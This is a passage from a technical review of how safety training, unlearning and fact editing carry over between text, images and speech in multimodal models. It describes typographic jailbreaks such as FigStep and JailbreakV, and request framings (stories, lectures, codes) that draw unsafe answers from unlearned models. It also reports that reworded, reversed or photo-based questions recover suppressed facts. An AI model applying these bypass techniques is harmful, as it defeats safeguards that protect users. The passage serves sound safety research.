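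That judge was a poor choice because it seems to overlook pictures. In a separate check, it recognised only 5 of 100 unsafe answers to questions whose danger lay in the image. A judge that ignores the image gives the same verdict with and without it, which the test counts as a leak. But Hu and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o, and between 92% and 100% of the pairs it judged unsafe were also unsafe as text alone. So the leak is real, though slightly smaller than they first reported. *CSR-Bench* (2026) makes the same criticism of earlier benchmarks.

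The objection applies directly to miniJailBreakV, one of the two image tests in the 2024 study. It applies less to Jailbreak in Pieces, because that attack leaves the harmful content out of the text. The fall from 75.7% to 7.5% on that test is still the study's best evidence that unlearning in text protects against image attacks. However, requests in this style often ask for step-by-step instructions for making whatever the picture shows, and a model could learn to respond cautiously to that wording.

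### What happens when the leak is closed

To test models without the leak, Hu and colleagues built a set of 2,241 image-question pairs. They used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful questions until the wording was harmless, and removed questions that still revealed the danger or had lost their meaning. In one pair, the user asks how much to use for fast results with "this equipment", and the image shows drugs and syringes. GPT-4o also judged the answers, counting both refusals and warnings as safe.

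The table compares the share of safe answers on VLSafe, where the question reveals the danger, with the share on the new set. Preference training here means DPO, which teaches the model to favour a safe answer over a harmful one.

| Model and training | Danger in the question | Danger only in the image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 25.3% | 6.6% |
| Refusal training with text | 99.6% | 14.0% |
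| Refusal training with images | 96.0% | 21.3% |
| Preference training with text | 98.0% | 14.0% |
| Preference training with images | 99.9% | 27.0% |
| Unlearning with text (NPO) | 99.0% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 77.5% | 13.8% |
| Refusal training with text | 99.9% | 67.4% |
| Refusal training with images | 99.2% | 78.4% |

Training with text does as well as training with images on VLSafe but worse in every comparison on the new set, where unlearning with text does worst. This version of unlearning used NPO for the harmful answers. Hu and colleagues do not report a result on the new set for the three-term loss.

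The two rows for preference training are the fairest comparison because both versions were trained on the same 30,000 examples, with and without the images, whereas the refusal training used different datasets for text and images. Preference training on text alone raised the share of safe answers by 7.4 points, about a third of the 20.4-point gain from training on text with images.

By contrast, refusal training with text raised Qwen2-VL-7B's share of safe answers by 54 points, or 83% of the gain from training with images. Most of these safe answers were warnings rather than refusals, which suggests that the model had often recognised the danger. A stronger model may be better at connecting an image with what it has learned from text. Qwen2-VL-7B may also have become more cautious about everything, which a test set without harmless pairs cannot rule out. In either case, the poor results for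 LLaVA-1.5 are no reason to expect equally poor results from newer models.

Hu and colleagues also used MM-SafetyBench. On its typographic images, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe answers 19.7% of the time before training, 62.4% after refusal training with text and 95.2% after refusal training with images. They attribute the gap between text and image training to the benchmark's wording, because many of its questions follow the pattern "the image shows", which never occurs in the text training data. Unfamiliar phrasing in the typed part of the input, as well as the picture, can therefore cause a failure to transfer.

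Training on written descriptions of images can also be more effective than training on the images themselves. In *Words Before Pixels*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the images in VLGuard, a safety dataset, into written descriptions and kept the accompanying questions. They then used NPO to train LLaVA-1.5-7B on different mixtures of the image and text versions and tested it on new image questions. The figures below give the share of questions that the model refused or answered irrelevantly.

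| Training examples | Unsafe questions | Safe questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 10.6% |
| 1,000 with images | 35.3% | 15.9% |
| 500 with images, 500 as text | 46.6% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 as text | 58.8% | 26.0% |
| 500 with images, 1,000 as text | 97.5% | 35.1% |

With 1,000 training examples in total, models trained on a larger share of text refused more unsafe questions, but the model trained on text alone also refused many more safe ones. The measure d′ (see the section on harmful images) shows how well a model separates the two groups. Training on 1,000 text examples raised it only from 0.7 to 0.9, so the training mostly made the model more reluctant to answer in general. The largest mixture raised d′ to 2.3, but it also had 500 more examples than the others, so combining text and images may not explain the whole gain.

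### Three model designs and two directions

Balaji and colleagues applied the three-term loss to the three designs described in the first section: LLaVA-1.5-7B with its two-layer connector, InstructBLIP-7B with its Q-Former, and IDEFICS-9B with cross-attention layers inside the language model. They also ran the reverse experiment, unlearning with images and testing with text.

For the text direction, they trained the backbone on 1,500 harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF and 617 normal questions from TruthfulQA, then tested it on 750 other typed requests and the 500 typographic images of FigStep. They then tested the same models on a typographic set they made, which has 11 styles of request. Some ask directly, and others use a fictional story, a university course, a foreign language or a simple code.

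The table shows the share of answers that Llama Guard 4 marked as unsafe, followed by the share without a refusal phrase.

| Model | FigStep, before unlearning | FigStep, after | Varied set, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.8% / 85.6% | 0.4% / 0.9% | 16.3% / 69.2% |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4% / 96.6% | 0.0% / 4.4% | 19.2% / 57.7% |
| IDEFICS | 0.3% / 92.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 39.4% / 64.4% |

On FigStep, unlearning with text seems to carry over almost perfectly to images, with unsafe answers below 0.5% in every model. The evidence is strong only for LLaVA-1.5 and weaker for InstructBLIP. IDEFICS gave almost no unsafe answers even before unlearning, so its result is little evidence that unlearning worked. It rarely refused, but perhaps it could not read the images well enough to follow the instructions in them.

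The typed prompt that came with each image also affects how much the FigStep result shows about reading images. In the FigStep pairs that Hu and colleagues examined, the typed question repeated the words in the image.

On the varied set, more than half of the answers contained no refusal. This doesn't show how much of the harmful behaviour suppressed by unlearning came back, although Balaji and colleagues describe it as a recovery of 58% to 69%. An answer without a refusal phrase may be harmless or incoherent, and the classifier marked only 16% to 39% as unsafe. The true share of harmful answers may be higher, since human reviewers found that the classifier misses many of them. The study also gives no results for these images before unlearning, which would be needed to calculate how much of the original behaviour returned.

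The two typographic sets differ in more than style. IDEFICS gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the FigStep images before unlearning and to 39.4% of the varied images after it. Unlearning is very unlikely to have made the model more dangerous, so either the varied images must be much better at drawing out unsafe answers or the classifier must treat them differently. Some of the example images also use ordinary teaching material on cybersecurity, which a model might reasonably discuss.

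The number of images in the varied set is uncertain. The paper reports 90, but five of the six percentages for this set cannot come from 90 answers. All six match whole numbers out of 104, such as 72 answers without a refusal for LLaVA-1.5 and 41 unsafe answers for IDEFICS. The appendix describes the 11 styles but does not give the number of images for any of them. The discrepancy is too small to change the main finding that the unlearned models answered many of these images and that some of the answers were harmful.

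### From images back to text

For the opposite direction, Balaji and colleagues trained the models on 1,500 attacks from JailbreakV and 1,500 ordinary image questions. Afterwards, the models answered fewer than 1% of 1,000 other JailbreakV attacks without a refusal phrase. To test transfer, the researchers wrote six typed questions on each of 12 harmful topics from the training data, such as explosives and drug synthesis. The table gives the results for these 72 questions, in the same order as before.

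| Model | Before unlearning | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 36.1% / 73.6% | 13.9% / 40.3% |
| InstructBLIP | 15.3% / 95.2% | 2.8% / 3.1% |
| IDEFICS | 31.9% / 100% | 9.7% / 31.9% |

The 13.9% for LLaVA-1.5 is 10 unsafe answers out of 72, down from 26. IDEFICS had 7 and InstructBLIP had 2. Some of the questions, such as one about the materials needed for controlled demolition in mining, have legitimate answers, so answering instead of refusing isn't always a failure.

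Balaji and colleagues conclude that transfer is weaker from images to text than from text to images. Their experiment can't isolate the effect of direction, because its two halves used different training data and different tests. The "image" training also included typed text from the JailbreakV attacks, which usually reveals the danger, as Hu and colleagues showed. The models therefore saw plenty of harmful text, but always beside an image, and may have learned to refuse such text mainly when an image accompanies it.

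The study attributes the differences between models to their connectors. It argues that InstructBLIP's Q-Former, which reduces each image to 32 vectors, ties images and text closely together, while LLaVA's simple connector lets the backbone process them separately. This explanation is plausible, but the study tests only one model of each design, and the models also differ in their encoders and training data. The repeated runs described below cast further doubt on the explanation.

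### Which part of the model must change

In the runs so far, training changed only the backbone. Balaji and colleagues also used the image data to train the image encoder alone, the connector alone (or the cross-attention layers in IDEFICS), and the backbone and connector together. Each cell in the table gives the share of answers without a refusal phrase, first for JailbreakV attacks and then for the 72 typed questions.

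| Part changed | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP | IDEFICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% / 73.6% | 90.1% / 95.2% | 76.5% / 100% |
| Encoder | 59.9% / 73.6% | 26.9% / 96.1% | 50.8% / 100% |
| Connector | 41.3% / 73.6% | 83.3% / 100% | 3.5% / 100% |
| Backbone | 0.3% / 44.4% | 0.4% / 2.8% | 0.0% / 4.2% |
| Backbone and connector | 0.1% / 26.4% | 88.5% / 91.7% | 0.0% / 36.1% |

Changing only the encoder or the connector had no effect on the answers to typed questions. Balaji and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful behaviour resides in the language model. In LLaVA-1.5 and IDEFICS, however, a typed question without an image never passes through the encoder or connector, so changing them cannot affect the answer, wherever the harmful behaviour resides.

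The results for JailbreakV attacks are more informative because images pass through every part of the model. Changing the backbone worked best in all three models, but in IDEFICS, changing only the cross-attention layers worked almost as well. This shows that a model can stop answering harmful image requests while its backbone and its answers to harmful typed requests stay the same, which a developer who tested only with images would miss.

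An inconsistency with an earlier result limits what the table can show about the designs. The backbone row repeats the earlier image-to-text experiment with the same stated set-up, yet IDEFICS did not refuse 4.2% of typed questions this time and 31.9% before. That 28-point difference is about as large as the difference between IDEFICS and InstructBLIP that the study attributes to their design.

The other concerns InstructBLIP. The paper's text describes changing the backbone and connector together as identical to changing the backbone alone, but the appendix gives 91.7% and 2.8% for typed questions, and 88.5% and 0.4% for attacks with images. The combined run evidently failed, so its figures do not show whether changing the connector helps or hurts.

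All three models date from 2023 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Balaji and colleagues tested only one unlearning method. They note that larger models, models trained on images from the start and other methods may behave differently. Their fix, CrossInf, limits training to selected parts of the backbone and reduced the rate of unsafe answers on the varied typographic set to 0%.

### Removing knowledge or training a refusal

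The second term of the loss trains the model to refuse, so a refusal after unlearning is weak evidence that anything else has changed. Counting refusal phrases gives even weaker evidence, because the model was trained to produce that kind of sentence.

In the answers that Chakraborty and colleagues published, the unlearned model seems to refuse requests that it still understands. When they asked how to smuggle the objects in a picture onto a plane, the model identified them as crack pipes and then said that helping would be inappropriate. A model that had lost the relevant knowledge might have misidentified the objects or given useless advice.

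Plain refusal training in text produces nearly the same results as the three-term loss. In tests by Hu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B responded safely to 95.8% of JailbreakV attacks after refusal training and 95.2% after training with the three-term loss. The harmful-answer term may remove knowledge that refusal training leaves in place, but these tests showed no benefit from that.

That term seems to make the refusal more robust in some conditions. When Chakraborty and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on the same FigStep images with each method, 28.5% of its answers to Jailbreak in Pieces attacks were unsafe after unlearning, compared with 61.1% after refusal training. They suggest that a model trained only to refuse keeps going once it has written a few harmful words, while an unlearned model has also learned to avoid such text. In one of their examples, the unlearned model begins to describe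 how to manufacture drug equipment, then stops and declines. This would mean that unlearning suppresses the harmful behaviour more strongly than refusal training does, but still doesn't remove it.

Balaji and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to look for changes inside the models. CKA compares the pattern of similarities among a set of inputs before and after training, and a value of 1 means the pattern is unchanged. After unlearning with text, LLaVA-1.5's CKA for harmful images was still 0.95, although the share of answers without a refusal phrase on FigStep had fallen from 85.6% to 0.9%. They conclude that training moved the boundary between answering and refusing but barely changed how the images are represented.

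One would expect the high CKA value if unlearning had mainly strengthened refusal, but the value does not by itself show that the knowledge is still there. CKA subtracts the average state before comparing, so it would stay at exactly 1 if training moved the model's state for every harmful image by the same amount in the same direction. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends largely on a single direction, so a large change in refusal could leave CKA almost unchanged.

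The unsafe answers to the varied typographic images are more direct evidence that the knowledge remains. If an unlearned model explains something dangerous because the request is phrased as a story or a lecture, it must still have that knowledge. This applies only to answers that really are harmful, and we can't estimate how much knowledge remains without results from before unlearning. A single fact is easier to check than harmful behaviour in general, because its correct answer is known in advance and a refusal is easy to tell apart from a wrong answer.

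## Unlearning facts by name and asking about them by picture or voice

To test whether models forget individual facts, Liu and colleagues built UNLINK-VL, a benchmark covering 250 real subjects, including people, landmarks, organisations and films. Each of its 11,906 questions comes in two forms, one with the subject's name and one with an image. The facts come from the public database Wikidata, and the models had already learned them in ordinary training. The researchers used one image of each subject for unlearning and a different one for testing, so a model that had only learned to react to the first image would not appear to have forgotten the fact.

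They ran the benchmark on two sizes of Qwen3-VL and on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which takes in images through cross-attention. The figures below are for Qwen3-VL-8B unless stated otherwise.

### Four ways to suppress a fact

Gradient ascent and NPO train on 13,173 passages that state true facts. DPO pairs each of these with a false version, and refusal training uses 10,000 questions with the answer "I don't know". Let p be the probability that the model gives to a true passage. Let ρ be p divided by its value before unlearning, and ρ_false the same ratio for the false passage. Training minimises one of these losses:

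Gradient ascent: log p

NPO: (2/β) · log(1 + ρ^β)

DPO: −log σ(β · log ρ_false − β · log ρ)

Refusal training: −log p("I don't know")

The researcher chooses the constant β, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1.

Gradient ascent pushes log p down at a constant rate, however unlikely the passage has become. NPO multiplies that push by 2ρ^β / (1 + ρ^β), where ρ is the passage's current probability divided by its original probability. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the passage becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the push falls to 54% of its initial strength once the passage is about 22,000 times less likely than before. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the true and false passages, so it can fall because the false one became more likely, even if the true one stayed as likely as before.

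In every comparison, NPO removed the most target knowledge. DPO removed the least and did the least damage to other facts.

### What a photograph still retrieves

The table shows the results for NPO when training changed all of the model's weights. The "other facts" concern 500 related subjects that the model was supposed to retain.

| Unlearned with → tested with | Target facts answered correctly | Relative fall | Other facts answered correctly | Relative fall |
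|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name → name | 85.1% → 49.8% | 41.5% | 82.3% → 67.4% | 18.1% |
| Name → image | 82.6% → 71.0% | 14.0% | 80.8% → 68.9% | 14.7% |
| Image → image | 82.6% → 45.2% | 45.3% | 80.8% → 66.1% | 18.2% |
| Image → name | 85.1% → 62.9% | 26.1% | 82.3% → 69.8% | 15.2% |

Unlearning facts with names reduced accuracy by 41.5% on questions that used names and 14.0% on questions that used images, so about 34% of the effect carried over to images. A developer who tested only with names would conclude that the model had lost two fifths of the facts, although it could still recall most of them when shown an image. When the facts were unlearned with images instead, 58% of the effect carried over to names.

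The pattern held for all four methods, whether training changed every weight or only small added matrices (a technique called LoRA). Between 19% and 34% of the effect carried over from names to images, and 58% to 66% from images to names. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B, trained only with LoRA, showed the same asymmetry.

Even the 34% may overstate how much forgetting transfers from names to images. When tested with images, the model that had unlearned by name lost 14.0% of the target facts and 14.7% of the facts it was supposed to keep, so general damage could explain the whole drop. Refusal training with LoRA was the most selective of the eight combinations of method and training type: the model lost 7.0% of the target facts and 4.0% of the others. When the NPO model unlearned from images and was tested by name, it lost 26.1% of the target facts and 15.2% of the others, so at least some of that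 forgetting was specific to the targets.

In the published example, when asked in text where Swift was born, the NPO model replied that it did not know the exact location. When shown her photograph, it answered "West Reading". Some models trained with LoRA instead answered the typed question with "Lancaster" or "South America", which count as forgetting but are false statements about a real person.

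Liu and colleagues also reworded every question and added 3,398 two-step questions, which ask for a fact about something linked to the subject, such as the state in which Swift's birthplace lies. The NPO model that had unlearned by name correctly answered 55.6% of the reworded typed questions, compared with 49.8% of the originals, so some of the forgetting depended on the wording. Its accuracy on typed two-step questions fell from 69.7% to 53.1%, a relative drop of 24%. With images, its accuracy fell less, from 79.4% to 69.4% on reworded questions and from 66.9% to 61.8% on two-step ones. In the image-to-name direction, accuracy was 66.3% on reworded questions and 57.8% on two-step ones.

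Liu and colleagues conclude that indirect questions can recover forgotten knowledge. The reworded questions are stronger evidence for this than the two-step ones, because a model may know that Swift comes from Pennsylvania without recalling the town.

Compared with LoRA, training all the weights lowered accuracy on target facts by a further 4 to 13 points, but it also lowered accuracy on retained facts by a further 5 to 9. The LoRA models kept most of their general abilities, but gradient ascent lowered accuracy on one set of science questions from 74% to 68–69%.

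### Benchmarks with other designs

Most earlier benchmarks trained a model on facts about fictional people and then tried to remove those facts. The best known comes from *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024). CLEAR adds computer-generated portraits of the fictional authors in a text-only benchmark. UMU-Bench resembles UNLINK-VL in design and also includes unlearning with mixed text and images, but relies mainly on fictional profiles. In *PPU-Bench* (2026), Guang, Zhan and colleagues used facts about public figures that the models had already learned.

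| Benchmark | Subjects | What it mainly varies | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLLMU-Bench | 500 fictional people, 153 celebrities | Unlearning method | Form of the unlearning data |
| CLEAR | 200 fictional authors | Form of the unlearning data | Unlearning method |
| UMU-Bench | 500 fictional people, 153 real | Form of the data in unlearning and testing | The facts |
| PPU-Bench | 500 public figures | Which facts about a person to forget | Unlearning with images |
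| UNLINK-VL | 250 real subjects | Form of the data in unlearning and testing | The facts |

Balaji and colleagues, the source for these descriptions of MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR, use this difference to explain why the benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on the value of unlearning with images. Methods designed for text often do better on MLLMU-Bench, while unlearning with text and images together does better on CLEAR. The CLEAR results need caution because, according to *MMUnlearner* (2025), CLEAR's generated portraits of the same person are too inconsistent for models to learn stable visual features.

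Testing unlearning on fictional facts makes it look easier than it is. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared how models unlearn real faces and landmarks with how they unlearn invented ones taught to them for the study. Under NPO, knowledge of the invented ones dropped sharply in the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly.

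They also give a theoretical reason. A model that learned a fact through fine-tuning can return to its earlier weights and lose nothing else, but this is impossible for a fact from its original training. Suppose that forgetting requires a drop of γ in the model's score on the target, and that the score changes by at most K per unit of movement in the weights. The weights must then move a distance of at least γ/K. If other knowledge suffers by at least μ/2 times the square of that distance, apart from a small possible gain, the cost is at least:

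μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

Here ε₀ limits how fast other knowledge could improve as the weights begin to move. When ε₀ is close to zero, doubling the required forgetting quadruples the minimum damage to other knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the squared penalty is a strong assumption, so the formula illustrates why removing real facts might damage other knowledge but does not prove that it always does.

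### Losing a face or losing a fact

After unlearning, a model can fail to answer a question about a photograph because it has lost either the fact or the ability to recognise the person. Guang and colleagues compared two tasks that separate these possibilities. One required removing everything about 30% of the people, and the other required removing sensitive facts about each person while keeping the rest.

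The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the target facts, before and after unlearning with gradient difference. This method combines gradient ascent on the targets with ordinary training on what the model should keep.

| Task | Question with a photograph | Question by name |
|---|---|---|
| Forget everything about some people | 60.4% → 14.0% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| Forget sensitive facts about each person | 65.3% → 34.8% | 60.2% → 31.2% |

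Forgetting did not carry over from photographs to names at all in the first task, but carried over completely in the second. Gemma-3-12B showed the same contrast. This is probably because a model can complete the first task by failing to recognise the people it must forget. In the second task, it still has to answer other questions about the same faces, so it has to suppress the facts themselves. The two tasks also involve different facts, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that the facts a model must keep strongly affect what it forgets.

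Tests with new photographs of the same people support this reading. The photographs brought back the most unlearned knowledge in the first task, where the unlearning seems to have worked by disrupting recognition.

The unlearning method matters too. Chew and colleagues tested nine methods on 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. Their training sets contain questions with and without images, so the results show which kind of question each method affects more, but not how far forgetting transfers from one kind to the other. The table gives the relative drop in performance on the target subjects for five of the methods, first for questions with images and then for text-only questions.

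| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 92.9% / 100.0% | 93.3% / 86.1% |
| RMU | 95.3% / 12.8% | 96.2% / 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 77.3% / 15.2% | 97.5% / 58.5% |
| NPO | 16.4% / 34.2% | 56.1% / 46.2% |
| KL minimisation | 45.0% / 71.3% | 2.4% / 3.1% |

RMU pushes the model's internal activations for the target towards a random vector. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it nearly eliminated correct answers to questions about images but left correct answers to typed questions almost intact. Gradient difference suppressed both kinds of answer, unlike in Guang and colleagues' first task, where the training used only photographs. It also substantially damaged knowledge that the model should have kept, lowering accuracy on multiple-choice questions with images from 86.7% to 56.7%.

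A very low score after unlearning does not show that a model resembles one that never learned the subject. After RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B answered only 2.5% of the multiple-choice questions with images correctly. Random guessing would score higher on questions with fewer than 40 options, so the model must either be avoiding the right answer or producing unusable output.

Reversing the question can also recover a fact. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, taught models facts about 60 fictional people and then tried to make them forget five. They tested facts that a model had known in both directions, so that it could give a person's address and also name the person who lived there. After one unlearning method changed selected weights in the language part of Qwen3-VL-8B, the model gave the right detail in 4% of cases when given the name, but still gave the right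 name in 60% of cases when given the detail.

Sun and colleagues also report that unlearning can make a model better at linking two images or records of the same person. After unlearning, Qwen3-VL-2B linked between 70% and 92.5% of pairs, up from 42.5%. This is weaker evidence, because every pair in the test matched, so the correct answer was always yes. The rate also rose for people the model was supposed to remember, so the model may just have become more likely to say yes.

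### Facts learned and unlearned through speech

Unlearning a fact in text should transfer more easily to spoken questions than to photographs, because a spoken question still contains the name. No published study appears to have unlearned facts in text and then tested them with speech. Sarwar and colleagues describe audio unlearning in general as relatively underexplored, and earlier work mostly concerned speech recognition, spoken keywords and speaker identity.

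The closest experiment is *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models* (Liu, 2026), a Meta study in which the model both learned and unlearned facts through speech. Liu trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on 2,000 spoken questions about roughly 800 fictional people, paired with written answers. Half the questions were about private details, such as phone numbers and salaries, and half were about harmless ones, such as hobbies. The test used the same questions, read by synthetic voices not used in training.

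After 40 passes through the data, the model revealed 49.4% of the private details. Because the model learned the facts in this short additional training, Liu could also train the ideal comparison model in the same way but without the private questions.

| Model | Private details revealed | Harmless questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 49.4% | 65.3% |
| Retrained without private details | 0.7% | 70.4% |
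| Gradient ascent, 10 passes | 24.5% | 65.1% |
| Gradient ascent, 15 passes | 9.7% | 62.1% |
| Gradient ascent, 25 passes | 1.0% | 37.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 8.5% | 50.4% |
| Refusal training | 7.9% | 43.7% |
| DPO, 30 passes | 8.6% | 53.7% |

Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model on the private details alone, then subtracts a fraction (here 0.3) of the resulting weight changes from the deployed model. DPO in this study trains the model to refuse rather than give the true answer, whereas in UNLINK-VL it trains the model to produce a false passage.

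Fifteen passes of gradient ascent removed 80% of the leakage and lowered the score on harmless questions by about 3 points. Getting close to the retrained model's leakage rate lowered that score by another 25 points. The retrained model lacks the private details and still answers harmless questions about the same people, so the drop comes from the unlearning method rather than the task itself. Accuracy in general conversation about audio fell less, from 61.2% to 57.4% after 25 passes.

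The forgetting held for new voices, but the test questions used the same wording as the training questions, and Liu did not ask them in typed form. Typed questions might recover some details that spoken questions no longer do, because the unlearning changed both the backbone and the connector that passes speech to it, and typed questions bypass the connector.

Billa found that transcript words emerge inside audio-language models, so unlearning with text could plausibly carry over to speech better than to photographs. This is still conjecture when it comes to unlearning facts.

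### Why two studies find opposite asymmetries

Balaji and colleagues found that unlearning carried over better from text to images than from images to text. UNLINK-VL shows the reverse, but the two studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Balaji and colleagues | UNLINK-VL |
|---|---|---|
| What the model should unlearn | Harmful behaviour in general | Facts about particular subjects |
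| Image test after text training | Requests written in images | Images that replace the name |
| Text test after image training | 72 typed questions on harmful topics | The same facts, asked by name |
| Measure | Unsafe answers and missing refusals | Correct answers |
| Models | Three vision-language models from 2023 | Qwen3-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision |
| Weaker direction | Images to text | Text to images |

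Safety training and unlearning carried over from images to text to a fairly similar degree. In LLaVA-1.5, safety training on images cut unsafe answers by 95% for requests with images and by 62% for typed ones, so about 65% of the effect carried over. For unlearning with NPO on UNLINK-VL, 58% carried over. More carried over in the other two models that Balaji and colleagues tested. The results differ mainly from text to images. Safety training on text cut LLaVA-1.5's unsafe answers to typographic images by 99%, while unlearning in text with NPO cut correct answers about images by 14%.

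The best-supported explanation for the gap is that the typographic images Balaji and colleagues used still contain the words of the request, whereas the photographs in UNLINK-VL replace the name.

For harmful behaviour, the results of Hu and colleagues support this explanation, because unlearning with text protected LLaVA-1.5 far better when the question stated the danger than when only the image showed it. The explanation is untested for facts. To test it directly, researchers could show a picture of the words "Taylor Swift" to the models that had unlearned facts by name. If the models failed to give her birthplace for that picture but still gave it for her photograph, the missing name would be the reason unlearning fails on photographs.

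UNLINK-VL partly tests whether refusals transfer better than forgotten facts. Its refusal training taught the model to say "I don't know", but accuracy fell by a relative 37.8% when questions used names and only 12.1% when they used images. Training a model to refuse is therefore not enough to make the change carry over to images.

The breadth of what the model must refuse could still matter. Many harmful requests activate the same refusal direction, so training on some of them can affect others, but a refusal to discuss Swift's birthplace has to be tied to Swift. Text training may tie it to the processing of her name in early layers, while the model identifies her in a photograph through different processing. Neither study tested this idea.

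Whether forgetting carries over from photographs to names can depend on which facts the model must keep. In the experiment by Guang and colleagues, with the same model and method, forgetting carried over completely in one task and not at all in the other. They trained the model with images, so it is unknown whether the choice of retained facts also affects transfer from names to photographs.

Chew and colleagues applied the same unlearning methods to LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. NPO reduced performance more on typed questions in LLaVA-1.5 and more on questions with images in Qwen3-VL, so the choice of model can change which kind of input is affected more. Because the two models differ in more than their connectors, the connector explanation that Balaji and colleagues propose remains conjecture.

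The two studies also measure answers of very different lengths. A refusal in the first few words can prevent a long harmful answer, but a model can reveal a fact in just a word or two. Neither study tested whether this difference affects transfer.

Text training in the study by Balaji and colleagues also had a much stronger effect than in UNLINK-VL, where models still answered half of the typed questions correctly even after NPO. A stronger change might carry over further, but a strong change does not always carry over. In the first task of Guang and colleagues, accuracy on photographs fell by more than three quarters while accuracy on names did not fall. None of these studies varied the strength of text training while keeping the target, the images and the model the same.

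## Editing a fact in text and checking it in images and speech

Unlearning usually changes weights throughout a model, which makes it hard to tell why the model still recalls an unlearned fact when given a photograph. Some knowledge edits change a single matrix in one layer, using a known formula that shows which inputs the edit can affect.

### Locating a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method that first locates a fact and then edits it. The first stage, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times. For "Taylor Swift was born in the town of", it works as follows:

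1. The clean run records every internal state and the probability of "West Reading".
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for her name, which lowers that probability.
3. The restoration run keeps the noise but puts back one clean state, at one token and one layer. If the probability recovers, the answer depends on information in that state.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a text model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original hidden state at layer 15, on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward networks contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They propose that feed-forward networks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject at the end of its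 name, and that attention later copies those facts to the end of the prompt.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

A feed-forward network contains two matrices with a nonlinear function between them. ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a lookup table. The input vector k is a key that identifies the subject, and the output Wk is a value that encodes the model's stored information about that subject.

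To change Swift's birthplace to Nashville, a researcher needs a key k* and a new value v*. The key is the average vector that enters W at the last token of "Taylor Swift", taken over short random texts that end with her name. A search then finds the value that makes "Nashville" most likely, while keeping the model's predictions after "Taylor Swift is a" close to the original ones. The edit replaces W with:

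Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C describes how keys normally vary and is computed from a large sample of keys from Wikipedia text. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, which is why the edit is called "rank-one". Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*, and of all the matrices that do this, Ŵ has the smallest squared error on the existing keys and values.

The formula also gives the effect on any other key k. The output shifts by s(k) · (v* − Wk*), where:

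s(k) = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

For the typed name, s is 1. If a photograph of Swift produces a key with s = 0.3 in the edited layer, that layer's output receives 30% of the correction, which may be too little to replace "West Reading" as the answer. If the model has not yet recognised her at that layer, s may be close to 0.

### The two links in a question about a picture

Answering a question about a photograph depends on two links, which *MC-MKE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formally separates. The identity link connects the image with an entity, here the photograph with Taylor Swift. The fact link connects the entity with the answer, here Taylor Swift with West Reading.

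A text edit might change a model's stored birthplace for Taylor Swift from West Reading to Nashville. When shown her photograph and asked where she was born, the model should then also answer "Nashville", provided that it identifies her and looks up her birthplace in the edited layer. The old answer can survive if the model identifies her only after that layer and retrieves the birthplace from later ones. It might also survive if the model learned to associate her face directly with West Reading.

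Some models recognise pictures late in their processing. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) asked 14 vision-language models for facts about entities that the models had correctly identified in images. They also asked each model's original language model the same questions, with the entities named in text. Eleven of the 14 vision-language models did worse than their original language models. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for its original language model.

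A version of causal tracing suggested a reason for the loss. The language models relied on early layers at the entity's name and later layers at the end of the prompt. When given a picture, three LLaVA models relied only on the later layers. For questions that these models got wrong but their language models got right, Venhoff and colleagues copied the early feed-forward outputs from the language model into the vision-language model. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, compared with 16% when they copied the outputs to random positions. Late recognition therefore explains only part of the loss.

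Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sites for names and for pictures, so a text edit should be more likely to carry over to pictures in those models. But early recognition may not be enough, because only about a third of the forgetting carried over from names to photographs in the newer Qwen3-VL. *DualEdit* (2025) also reports that text and image representations are most sensitive to editing at different layers.

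Whether the model reasons in writing before it answers could also affect whether a text edit holds for pictures. When Venhoff and colleagues prompted the models to reason this way, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on pictures rose from 28% to 43%, though LLaVA-1.5-7B's fell by a point. If the reasoning includes the entity's name, the name enters the backbone as ordinary tokens and can trigger the edit. The same edited model might then say "Nashville" after reasoning and "West Reading" when it answers directly.

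### Text edits tested with pictures

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?*, tested this transfer directly. In one example, they changed the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* from John Fowles to William Gibson in text, then showed a picture of the book and asked who wrote it. They compared five methods:

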